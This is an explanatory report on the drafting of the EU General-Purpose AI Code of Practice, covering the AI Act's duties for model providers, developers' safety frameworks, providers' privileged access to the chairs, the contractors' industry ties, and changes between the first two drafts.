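# How frontier AI developers influenced the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

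## The EU law behind the code and the developers' own safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe how a company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, in a process with about a thousand participants. The participants included the companies whose models the rules cover, and critics argued before the final text appeared that a few of those companies had too much say in it.

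The AI Act and the safety policies that the leading developers had written for themselves both existed before drafting began, and both bear on that charge. The Act left much for the code to decide and gave model developers a particular role in drafting it.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for the underlying models. A model that can do almost any task does not fit that scheme well. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament pushed for duties on model developers themselves. Negotiations stalled in November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for such models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph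 Alpha, a German one, had lobbied for light regulation. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties but left the detail to a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) links the vagueness of these provisions to their late addition. Standards bodies were too slow to write technical specifications before the duties took effect, so the legislators opted for a code.

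The Act's word for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is "provider". Article 53 puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, as set out in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request;
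- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights-holders' refusals to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that organised the drafting of the code and now enforces these rules.

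Providers of open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models available. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider can try to rebut the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) saw a mismatch between the 5 to 15 providers that the code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to at any time and the roughly 33 models already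 above the threshold. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a large provider may have several models.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article is only a few sentences long and does not name particular risks, set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, or specify who should do the testing. A provider reading it in 2024 could not have known how much documentation it would have to give the AI Office.

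### Who writes a code, and what happens without one

Article 56 leaves those open questions to the code. Its first two paragraphs require the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes, "taking into account international approaches", and list what a code should cover. The list includes the type and nature of the systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The drafters were therefore to decide both which risks a developer must look for and how it should look for them.

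Paragraph 3 describes a stronger role for model providers than for other stakeholders. The AI Office "may invite" every provider of a general-purpose model, along with the relevant national authorities, to take part in drawing up a code. Civil society groups, industry, academics and others with a stake in the matter, including downstream companies and independent experts, "may support the process". This text is from the *Article 56* page of an online edition of the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The explanatory paragraph behind the article, on the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, uses even weaker wording for civil society, which the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult".

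Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act gives providers the leading role. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, report only that the AI Office may encourage relevant stakeholders to take part. The Act's verbs support Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, but the paragraph gives providers less than "leading role" suggests. "May invite" creates no right to an invitation, and nothing in the article gives providers a vote on the text or a veto over it. Paragraph 4 also weighs against a leading role, since it requires the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to aim for a code that takes due account of the interests of all parties, including the people whom AI affects.

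The article does not mention chairs. When the AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, it put in charge a group that the law lists among the supporters. That choice weakened the providers' formal position, but the same paragraph of the article gave the AI Office a ready legal defence for any meeting to which it invited only providers.

Several later paragraphs also mattered in the drafting. A code should contain commitments or measures and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators, which are specific tests of whether a company has met a measure. Participants should report regularly on what they have done, and both the indicators and the reporting should reflect differences in company size. A provider whose models carry no systemic risk may limit itself to the parts of the code that cover Article 53.

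Paragraph 9 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties began to apply. The drafters missed it by ten weeks. The paragraph also allowed the Commission to write its own "common rules" through an implementing act if nobody could finalise a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the finished one inadequate. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, subject to a committee of member-state experts.

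This arrangement could give both sides leverage. A developer that wrecked the code risked binding rules from the Commission. But the Commission "may" write such rules but does not have to, and it had little wish to write them in a hurry for a technology its own staff were still learning about. The developers also knew that a refusal by the major companies to sign the code would embarrass the Commission.

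Under paragraph 6, the Act originally also let the Commission approve a finished code by implementing act and so give it "general validity within the Union". In August 2025, Marcelin and Apraxine still listed this as a possible next step, which the member states' experts could have blocked by qualified majority. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted the power. Recital 41 of that regulation says approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It also keeps its power to write common rules.

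### What a signature is worth

A provider that signs the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following one brings a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the company meets the law to the extent that the standard covers it. Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation states that the code brings no such presumption. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does, but the recital is the better authority. The code itself, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

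The benefits of signing are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and it trusts them more because they are open about their measures. It also promised that if a signatory had not carried out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would at first treat it as acting in good faith and help it carry out the rest. A company can sign only some chapters, losing the benefits just for those it leaves out, and it can withdraw its signature at any time.

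A provider that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties under the Act. Articles 53 and 55 require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's measures. The AI Office may also make more requests for information and model access, because it knows less about what the provider is doing. Soder and Prović put the maximum fine for breaking the Act at 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

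The gap analysis makes the code matter even to companies that never sign it. If the AI Office assesses every provider against the code, a provider has reason to contest the wording of a draft even if it doesn't plan to sign the final version. Meta, the best-known company to refuse, has as much reason to do so as the companies that signed.

### The developers' frameworks in 2024

Article 55 told providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and in September 2024 very few documents anywhere described how to do that for a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability. Developers had written the most detailed of them. (This applies to the safety chapter only. The copyright rules come out of existing EU law, and the developers' safety policies had no counterpart to them.)

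These developer frameworks are company policies on dangerous capabilities. They share a basic idea, known in AI policy as an if-then commitment, that if a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. For example, one capability in Anthropic's October 2024 policy is being able to significantly help someone with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic tests its models for signs of this capability. If a model reaches the threshold, or if Anthropic cannot rule out that it has, the company must apply stricter protections. Some make it hard for users to extract the dangerous help even with persistent effort, and others make it hard for criminals to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the protections are not ready, Anthropic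 must find interim measures that give the same assurance or hold the model back.

Anthropic acted on this condition in May 2025, while the chairs were finishing the code, by releasing Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, though it had not established that it had.

The scheme appeals partly because people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen when they do, and because a company has to take the more burdensome measures only once its own tests detect the danger. Its weakness is that the company picks the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the policy, and nobody outside the company has the authority to object while the document is voluntary.

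Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would score a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if no score was critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and planned regular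 tests to give warning before a model reached one. Of the three, it was the least definite about what would happen once a model did. Google DeepMind described it as a first version, which it aimed to put into practice by early 2025.

Governments then turned the three companies' practice into something like an industry norm. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the three that already had frameworks and Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds the company had set for itself. This is narrower than the pledge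 Soder and Prović describe, which is to cease development if safety cannot be guaranteed. As they correctly note, the commitments came with no specific guidance on implementation and no oversight.

The French summit took place in February 2025, about halfway through the drafting of the code. Several signatories, including Meta, published their first frameworks in the days before it, so some developers were writing a voluntary safety policy in the same months that they were commenting on drafts of the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced their 2024 frameworks. A company that signs the code's safety chapter for a model with systemic risk must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which it cannot drop or rewrite as freely as a voluntary policy.

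## Who had access to the drafters, September 2024 to spring 2025

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, with a public consultation and an invitation to apply to take part. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) allowed model providers to join everything open to other participants and also provided for separate workshops between providers and the chairs. Critics attacked this arrangement the following spring.

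### How the drafting worked

The consultation received 427 submissions, which the AI Office intended as the basis of the first draft. All the applicants it accepted then joined a plenary that met only online. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting on 30 September 2024. The plenary had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered, respectively, how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise its own risk management.

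The chairs wrote a draft, the working groups discussed it, participants commented in writing, and the chairs revised it. They went through this cycle three times. The AI Office described the chairs' main task as synthesising what participants submitted, and it wanted the final code to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while still implementing the law convincingly. The procedure included no vote, so the chairs had to decide how much weight each argument deserved. A chance to explain a position to them directly was therefore valuable.

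The AI Office called its role facilitation, but it also chose the chairs, decided who was eligible to participate and hired a contractor to help. The working group on risk assessment was to start from the office's proposed list of risks. One of the chairs coordinated the drafts across all four groups "in close cooperation" with the office. The office and the AI Board would later judge whether the finished code was adequate.

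The entry rules differed by group. Model providers, downstream companies and trade associations had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Civil society organisations needed an establishment in the EU and had to represent a wider group. Individual academics and experts needed only relevant expertise and took part in a personal capacity. A Californian campaign group with no European office therefore could not join, even though a Californian developer preparing its European launch could. The group's staff might still get in as individual experts. The AI Office justified these rules on the grounds that the Act was meant as a law for the EU's internal market.

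National governments also had separate meetings with the chairs. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs presented their first draft to a group of national experts on 27 November 2024, then spoke to the AI Board on 10 December and to a European Parliament working group the next day.

The European Commission later counted over 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops across the whole process. It did not break the workshops down by who attended, so the total does not show how the chairs divided their time.

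### The thirteen chairs

Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as chairs when they applied to join the plenary. The AI Office said it would judge them on expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. Candidates could not have financial or other interests that might compromise their impartiality. They also had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the code and commit to acting in the public interest. The AI Office said it might publish these declarations.

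The chairs were unpaid, although the job required weekly work, with some intensive periods, over at least seven months. Such terms favour people whose university or institute will pay for their time, which may be one reason all but one of the thirteen came from academia, research institutes or nonprofits.

In the last week of September 2024, three members of the European Parliament, the conservative Axel Voss, the liberal Svenja Hahn and the Green Kim van Sparrentak, asked the Commission in writing how it was choosing the chairs and how they could deliver an adequate code in so little time. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names on 30 September, Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs*, suggested that the appointments were late because the Commission's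 leadership was changing. Parltrack's *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN*, a log of parliamentary business, lists the question on the appointments only under 5 December, two weeks before the chairs published their second draft.

The European Commission published short biographies with the names of the chairs and vice-chairs, and a copy survives in the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian deep-learning researcher, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, chaired the group on company governance. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The other eight were vice-chairs.

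Only one of the thirteen biographies includes a job at a leading model developer. Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair for risk assessment, had worked at DeepMind on simulated environments for training groups of AI agents. He later helped build the technical research team at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and by 2024 was an independent systems designer. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair for risk mitigation, had been a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups that his biography does not name. Some of Oliver's 25 years of research were in industry.

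That is very little evidence for a charge of capture. But the biographies are one-paragraph announcements, which would leave out the shareholdings, research grants and consulting work that a declaration of interests is meant to disclose. They were also written before the drafting began, so they don't cover where anyone went afterwards. Still, based on what is documented, the chairs' careers give less cause for concern than the list of people they met.

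### Workshops, working groups and surveys

The chairs met the model providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before publishing a first draft. In its announcement of the meeting, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (European Commission, 2024), the AI Office called such workshops "crucial" because providers could discuss the code directly with the chairs. The chairs were to lead the discussion with questions, some based on what the providers had written in the consultation. The meeting followed Chatham House rules, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with everyone in the plenary.

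All groups could answer the consultation and attend the kick-off in September, but the working groups did not meet to discuss the content until 18 November, when they already had a draft. The Commission's announcement of the first draft, which the website The Internet of Things reposted as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists two inputs, the consultation and the provider workshop. Providers therefore had a say in what the chairs wrote in the first draft, and influencing a draft at that stage is usually easier than getting something removed later.

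The announcements of the drafts and the March 2025 version of the European Commission's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, together give the rest of the timetable.

| Round | Working groups | Provider workshops | Deadline for written comments | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | None | 23 October 2024 | Consultation opened 30 July 2024 | 427 |
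| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | Before 19 December | 28 November | 354 |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 20 January | 15 January | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | 30 March | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |

The second round was the least convenient for anyone outside the provider workshops. Participants had four weeks to comment, including Christmas and New Year. The groups on governance and copyright met on 16 and 17 January, after the deadline for written comments. The providers had their workshop the following week, when they could respond to everything that had come up.

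The submission counts come from the Commission's February 2026 reply to a researcher's request for access to documents. The number of general forms fell by more than half between the first draft and the third. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the first draft had a single form while the later ones had a separate form for risk assessment, and some people who would have put everything into one form may have used only the risk assessment form. The second and third drafts are easier to compare, and submissions of each form fell by about 30% between them. Fatigue, the shorter deadline of 19 days, or a belief that little would still change could explain this drop. The forms and consultation replies add up to 1,425, somewhat below the Commission's total of over 1,600, possibly because the researcher's list does not cover every form.

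Filling in the survey on the first draft took substantial work. *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a copy posted by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, has two types of question for every section, measure and sub-measure of the draft. One type is an opinion rating. Participants had two weeks to respond. The ratings, at least, were quick to tally, and the chairs had only three weeks between the survey's deadline and the publication of their next draft.

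Civil society organisations got their own workshop on 24 March 2025, in the last of the three rounds. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described it as the chairs' plan and mentioned similar workshops for downstream companies. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, had contributed since September 2024. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), it thanked the chairs for the workshop and praised their openness and constructive approach "throughout the process". But it found significant shortcomings for consumers in the third draft, and it commented on only two topics because it expected little room for substantial changes by then.

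The Commission treated providers differently because they were the code's "main addressees". This reason has some merit. The chairs were writing instructions for testing and securing frontier models, and in 2024 few people outside the developers had done either at scale. A chair who wants to know whether a proposed evaluation is feasible needs to ask the people who would run it, and they are unlikely to answer frankly in front of a thousand others. The meetings with providers also let the chairs press a company on a claim it had made in writing.

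The argument is much weaker for copyright, because authors and publishers know as much about their side of the dispute as developers know about theirs, and the outcome affects them just as directly. Yet the agenda of the first provider workshop included transparency and copyright, and rights-holders had no equivalent meeting before the first draft.

### The April 2025 investigation

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both monitor corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, the most detailed account of how the process looked from inside. It is based on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. In those papers the two companies objected to measures in the first two drafts, some of which the chairs then softened in the third. Experts from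 the member states' governments were meeting the chairs separately, so the papers gave the companies another route to the drafters.

According to the investigation, nearly 400 organisations were approved to take part. About thirty were invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of these were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European companies such as Mistral and Finland's Silo AI were also invited. The other 350 or so organisations could participate only through the working groups, plenaries and written forms.

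In those meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, although some sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said there was no chat, only emoji reactions to other speakers. Participants could not unmute themselves. They could apply for a slot to speak about a draft, but the deadline sometimes passed before they received the draft. The Commission describes the November meetings more favourably, saying they included verbal feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. Both accounts could be accurate if a few people spoke and the rest could only vote, answer polls and react with emojis.

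Participants also had trouble finding out who else was there. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Small organisations needed allies because many relied on one or two people for all of the work, and they can follow a process like this only by dividing it among themselves. The researcher who wrote to the Commission in December 2025 was still asking for a list of participants.

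Before the first provider workshop, the AI Office promised to provide minutes, and in December 2024 the Commission repeated that all plenary participants would get them. The investigation's sources said that participants never received them. The documents the Commission identified in 2026 include five sets of workshop minutes, so someone evidently wrote them, but it remains unclear whether anyone circulated them at the time. If the sources are right, this is the most serious of the procedural complaints, because the AI Office had offered the minutes to the other participants to make up for their absence from the workshops.

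The investigation has limits as a source. Its publishers exist to expose corporate influence, and they had a conclusion to promote while the text could still be changed. Much of the detail comes from anonymous sources, and every interviewee whose affiliation it gives comes from civil society, a think tank, a writers' organisation or a university. It quotes none of the chairs and takes the developers' views only from their papers and public remarks. It also slightly overstates a few details. For instance, it describes the third draft as "nearly a month" late, but the chairs had announced it for the week of 17 February and published it on 11 March.

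The Commission's own announcements describe the provider workshops and their dates, so the central finding about access does not depend on anonymous sources. Some of the named witnesses stood by their criticism in public. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council confirms that two of its representatives spoke to the investigators, and it calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The findings about what happened inside meetings, such as the side-stepped questions, are weaker because outsiders cannot check either version.

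The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is wrong, because the AI Office's July 2024 call offered providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission had earlier defended this difference with its argument about main addressees.

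Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Providers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, and numbers mattered on Slido, where 350 organisations could vote their questions to the top. But numbers mattered less to the chairs, who weighed arguments, and Google had ample opportunity to make its own in the private meeting and the provider workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and gave providers direct access.

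The usual alternative, a technical standards committee, would have been worse for civil society. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European committee writing standards under the Act draws its members largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part or do not know that they can. Soder and Prović thought that having independent chairs mediate between many participants could be a more legitimate way to write such rules, but they warned that participation could be only for show.

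Some participants concluded that this had already happened. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, had raised the risks that deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate output from language models pose to reliable information. It walked out before the end of April 2025. Others considered leaving but stayed. One civil society representative told the investigators that staying would help to "rubber stamp" the process, but that the code's minimum requirements might fall further if they left.

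Gardhouse and colleagues also write that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". This is less independent support for the critics than it appears, because Oueslati, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote one of the works they cite on the code. That work, the opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), is mainly about privileged access in the last months of drafting.

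### The contractors

The AI Office was a new unit with a nine-month deadline, and it hired outside help. *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported in early July that external consultants would manage the drafting process. Four weeks later, the AI Office's call described a narrower job of logistics and administration, "such as consolidating inputs and coordinating stakeholder engagement". The contract went to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

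Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner-of-the-year award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

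Wavestone earns money by installing Microsoft's AI products, so it has an interest in how the EU regulates them, even if Microsoft is not its client. Earlier reporting said Wavestone had no general-purpose model providers among its clients. That may be technically correct, because the clients in the Copilot work would be the French companies.

Whether the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. People who had dealt with them told the investigators that the contractors handled communications, collected questions to prepare for meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting. This last task is the sensitive one because the chairs had 354 submissions to get through in three weeks and may have relied on summaries, which can leave things out. No evidence has emerged that anyone slanted a summary. Wavestone would not tell the investigators what its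 tasks were, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

One could check this by comparing the summaries with the submissions. The researcher's 2026 request covers the submissions and about eight documents on the contract and its progress. The Commission has since replied with three batches of attachments, but there appears to be no published study of them yet.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in early June 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which the groups accused of having a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with "conflicting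 interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators had consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be politically and democratically problematic.

The complaint had a precedent from 2020, probably the case described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman criticises Commission following BlackRock contract inquiry*. The Commission had hired BlackRock, an asset manager, for a study in a field where the company had a financial and regulatory interest. Anjinho's predecessor, Emily O'Reilly, asked the Commission to improve its guidelines for assessing bidders and to consider stricter conflict-of-interest rules. A similar finding on the code's contractors would have embarrassed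 the Commission but left the code's text unchanged.

No outcome of the complaint is public as of December 2026. In spring 2026, Anjinho listed her office's three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about the contractors. One was about the code, but it came from a member of the European Parliament who objected that the code exempts providers in some cases from documenting their models' energy consumption.

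## The first two drafts, November and December 2024

The chairs wrote their first draft in about six weeks and called it "light in detail". The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has 22 measures and dozens of open questions for participants, such as what makes an outside evaluator suitable. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed five weeks later, with much more detail under 21 commitments. The chairs had had little time to work through the feedback, and they warned that the draft was still provisional and that they could later drop suggestions they had adopted in December.

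### The framework template

The first draft opens with six drafting principles. The chairs wanted measures that respect EU values and fundamental rights, follow the Act and international approaches, and are proportionate to the risk. They also wanted simpler compliance for small companies, rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and more sharing of safety tools and evidence among developers, researchers and governments.

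Under proportionality, the chairs suggested "if-then" requirements of the kind the developers' frameworks already used. Measure 7 committed every signatory whose model carries systemic risk to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, and the measures after it set out contents that resembled Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in outline. A signatory would sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, including one at which the risk is intolerable without safeguards (Sub-Measure 9.3), assign mitigations to each tier (Measure 12), and set conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model (Sub-Measure 14.1).

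All of this was in the text on 14 November 2024, before participants had any wording to lobby over, so the pressure of early 2025 cannot explain it. The providers could have recommended their frameworks earlier, in the consultation or at the October workshop, but they had little need to. The frameworks were public, and the chairs list the Seoul commitments among the international approaches they used. Recital 114 of the Act also gives "risk-management policies" as an example of what a provider should have.

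Some of the developers' influence therefore came through the template the chairs started from, so it does not appear in wording that the chairs softened between drafts.

The chairs adopted the developers' format but limited their freedom by adding a minimum list of risks, outside testing and a duty to show the documents to the AI Office. Each signatory would still define its own tiers. In the second draft the chairs tried to limit that discretion by asking for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible (Measure 4.2). A signatory should also take other published frameworks into account (Measure 4.6), and one proposed indicator was whether its framework matched those of similar providers in rigour, breadth and depth (KPI 15.5). These comparisons put pressure on a company that lags behind its competitors, but if the leading developers all weakened their frameworks,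 the standard for comparison would also fall.

### Five provisions in the two drafts

The first draft calls the risk list a taxonomy, the Safety and Security Framework an "SSF", and the report on each model an "SSR". The second draft renames the SSR the "Model Report".

| Provision | First draft, 14 November 2024 | Second draft, 19 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Measure 6: signatories "will treat the following as systemic risks" (six risks) and "may identify further systemic risks" | Commitment 3: signatories "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" (five risks) and "commit to considering" others |
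| External assessment before release | Sub-Measure 17.1: "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Measure 16.1: "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment", under either of two conditions |
| Key performance indicators | Announced, but none written | More than 60, all preliminary, many with numerical targets |
| Copyright: lawful access to training content | Measure 4: "commit to ensure that they have lawful access" | Measure 2.4: "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they have lawful access" |
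| Publication of safety documents | Measure 22: "publishing their SSF and SSRs" | Commitment 21: the Framework and "Model Reports or similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" |

The six risks in the first draft were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. All but discrimination resemble categories that OpenAI or Google DeepMind already had in their frameworks. Under the draft, signatories "may" also consider other risks, such as major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements or harm to public health. The code therefore separated mandatory and optional risks from the start, as *Human rights are universal, not optional*, a later opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, also notes. The second draft put the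 two groups under separate headings.

The second draft also folded automated AI research into a broader risk, "loss of human oversight", leaving five risks. The chairs narrowed the entry on manipulation by removing references to misinformation and loss of trust in the media. Their two provisions on the optional tier were inconsistent. Under Section 3.3, signatories "commit to considering" the additional risks, which now included child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Under Commitment 7, which governs how a company identifies risks, they "are invited to draw from" the same list. A signatory that wanted to do little could have relied on the wording in Commitment 7.

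The chairs also published the considerations behind their selection, including whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of a risk can be assessed. This test is sensible because it avoids requiring assessments that nobody knows how to do, but it favours the risks that companies had already chosen to study. The AI Office noted that the list might eventually belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that sign the code and those that don't.

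**External assessment.** Sub-Measure 17.1 has no exceptions, although the word "sufficient" is open to interpretation. Measure 16.1 applies only if the provider cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacks the expertise to do the assessment itself. A provider that looks for a qualified assessor in good faith and finds none may rely on its own staff and explain why. A provider may also reject an assessor's conclusions, as long as it records the disagreement in the Model Report.

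These conditions weaken the commitment less than they seem to. A company releasing the most capable model yet would struggle to show that it was no riskier than earlier models, so outside testing would still cover the releases where it matters most. The more serious weakness is that the provider makes the first judgement about whether it needs an assessor.

The rules for testing after release became stricter in the second draft. In the first draft, the chairs only suggested protecting independent researchers from retaliation. Measure 16.2 of the second draft committed providers of closed models to a "safe harbour" for these researchers. Its proposed indicators included access within 30 days of a request and a right to publish findings after a 60-day notification period. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected to the original version.

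The most intrusive key performance indicators (KPIs) concerned elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can really do, for example by giving it tools or switching off its safeguards. Evaluators who skimp on it can make a dangerous model look safe. For the highest risk tiers, KPI 10.4.1 set a target that engineering hours on elicitation reach 75% of those on the company's largest internal non-safety project. KPI 10.7.1 set a target for exploratory safety research of 10% of research hours at larger companies, and zero at small companies and those that release only open-source models.

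Developers had a good case against counting hours. Hours measure effort, and a company that automated its testing would score worse. The chairs themselves warned against unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics" in their principles. But other indicators were easy to check and hard to call arbitrary, such as the 30-day limit for giving researchers access, or the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level (KPI 4.2.1, target 100%).

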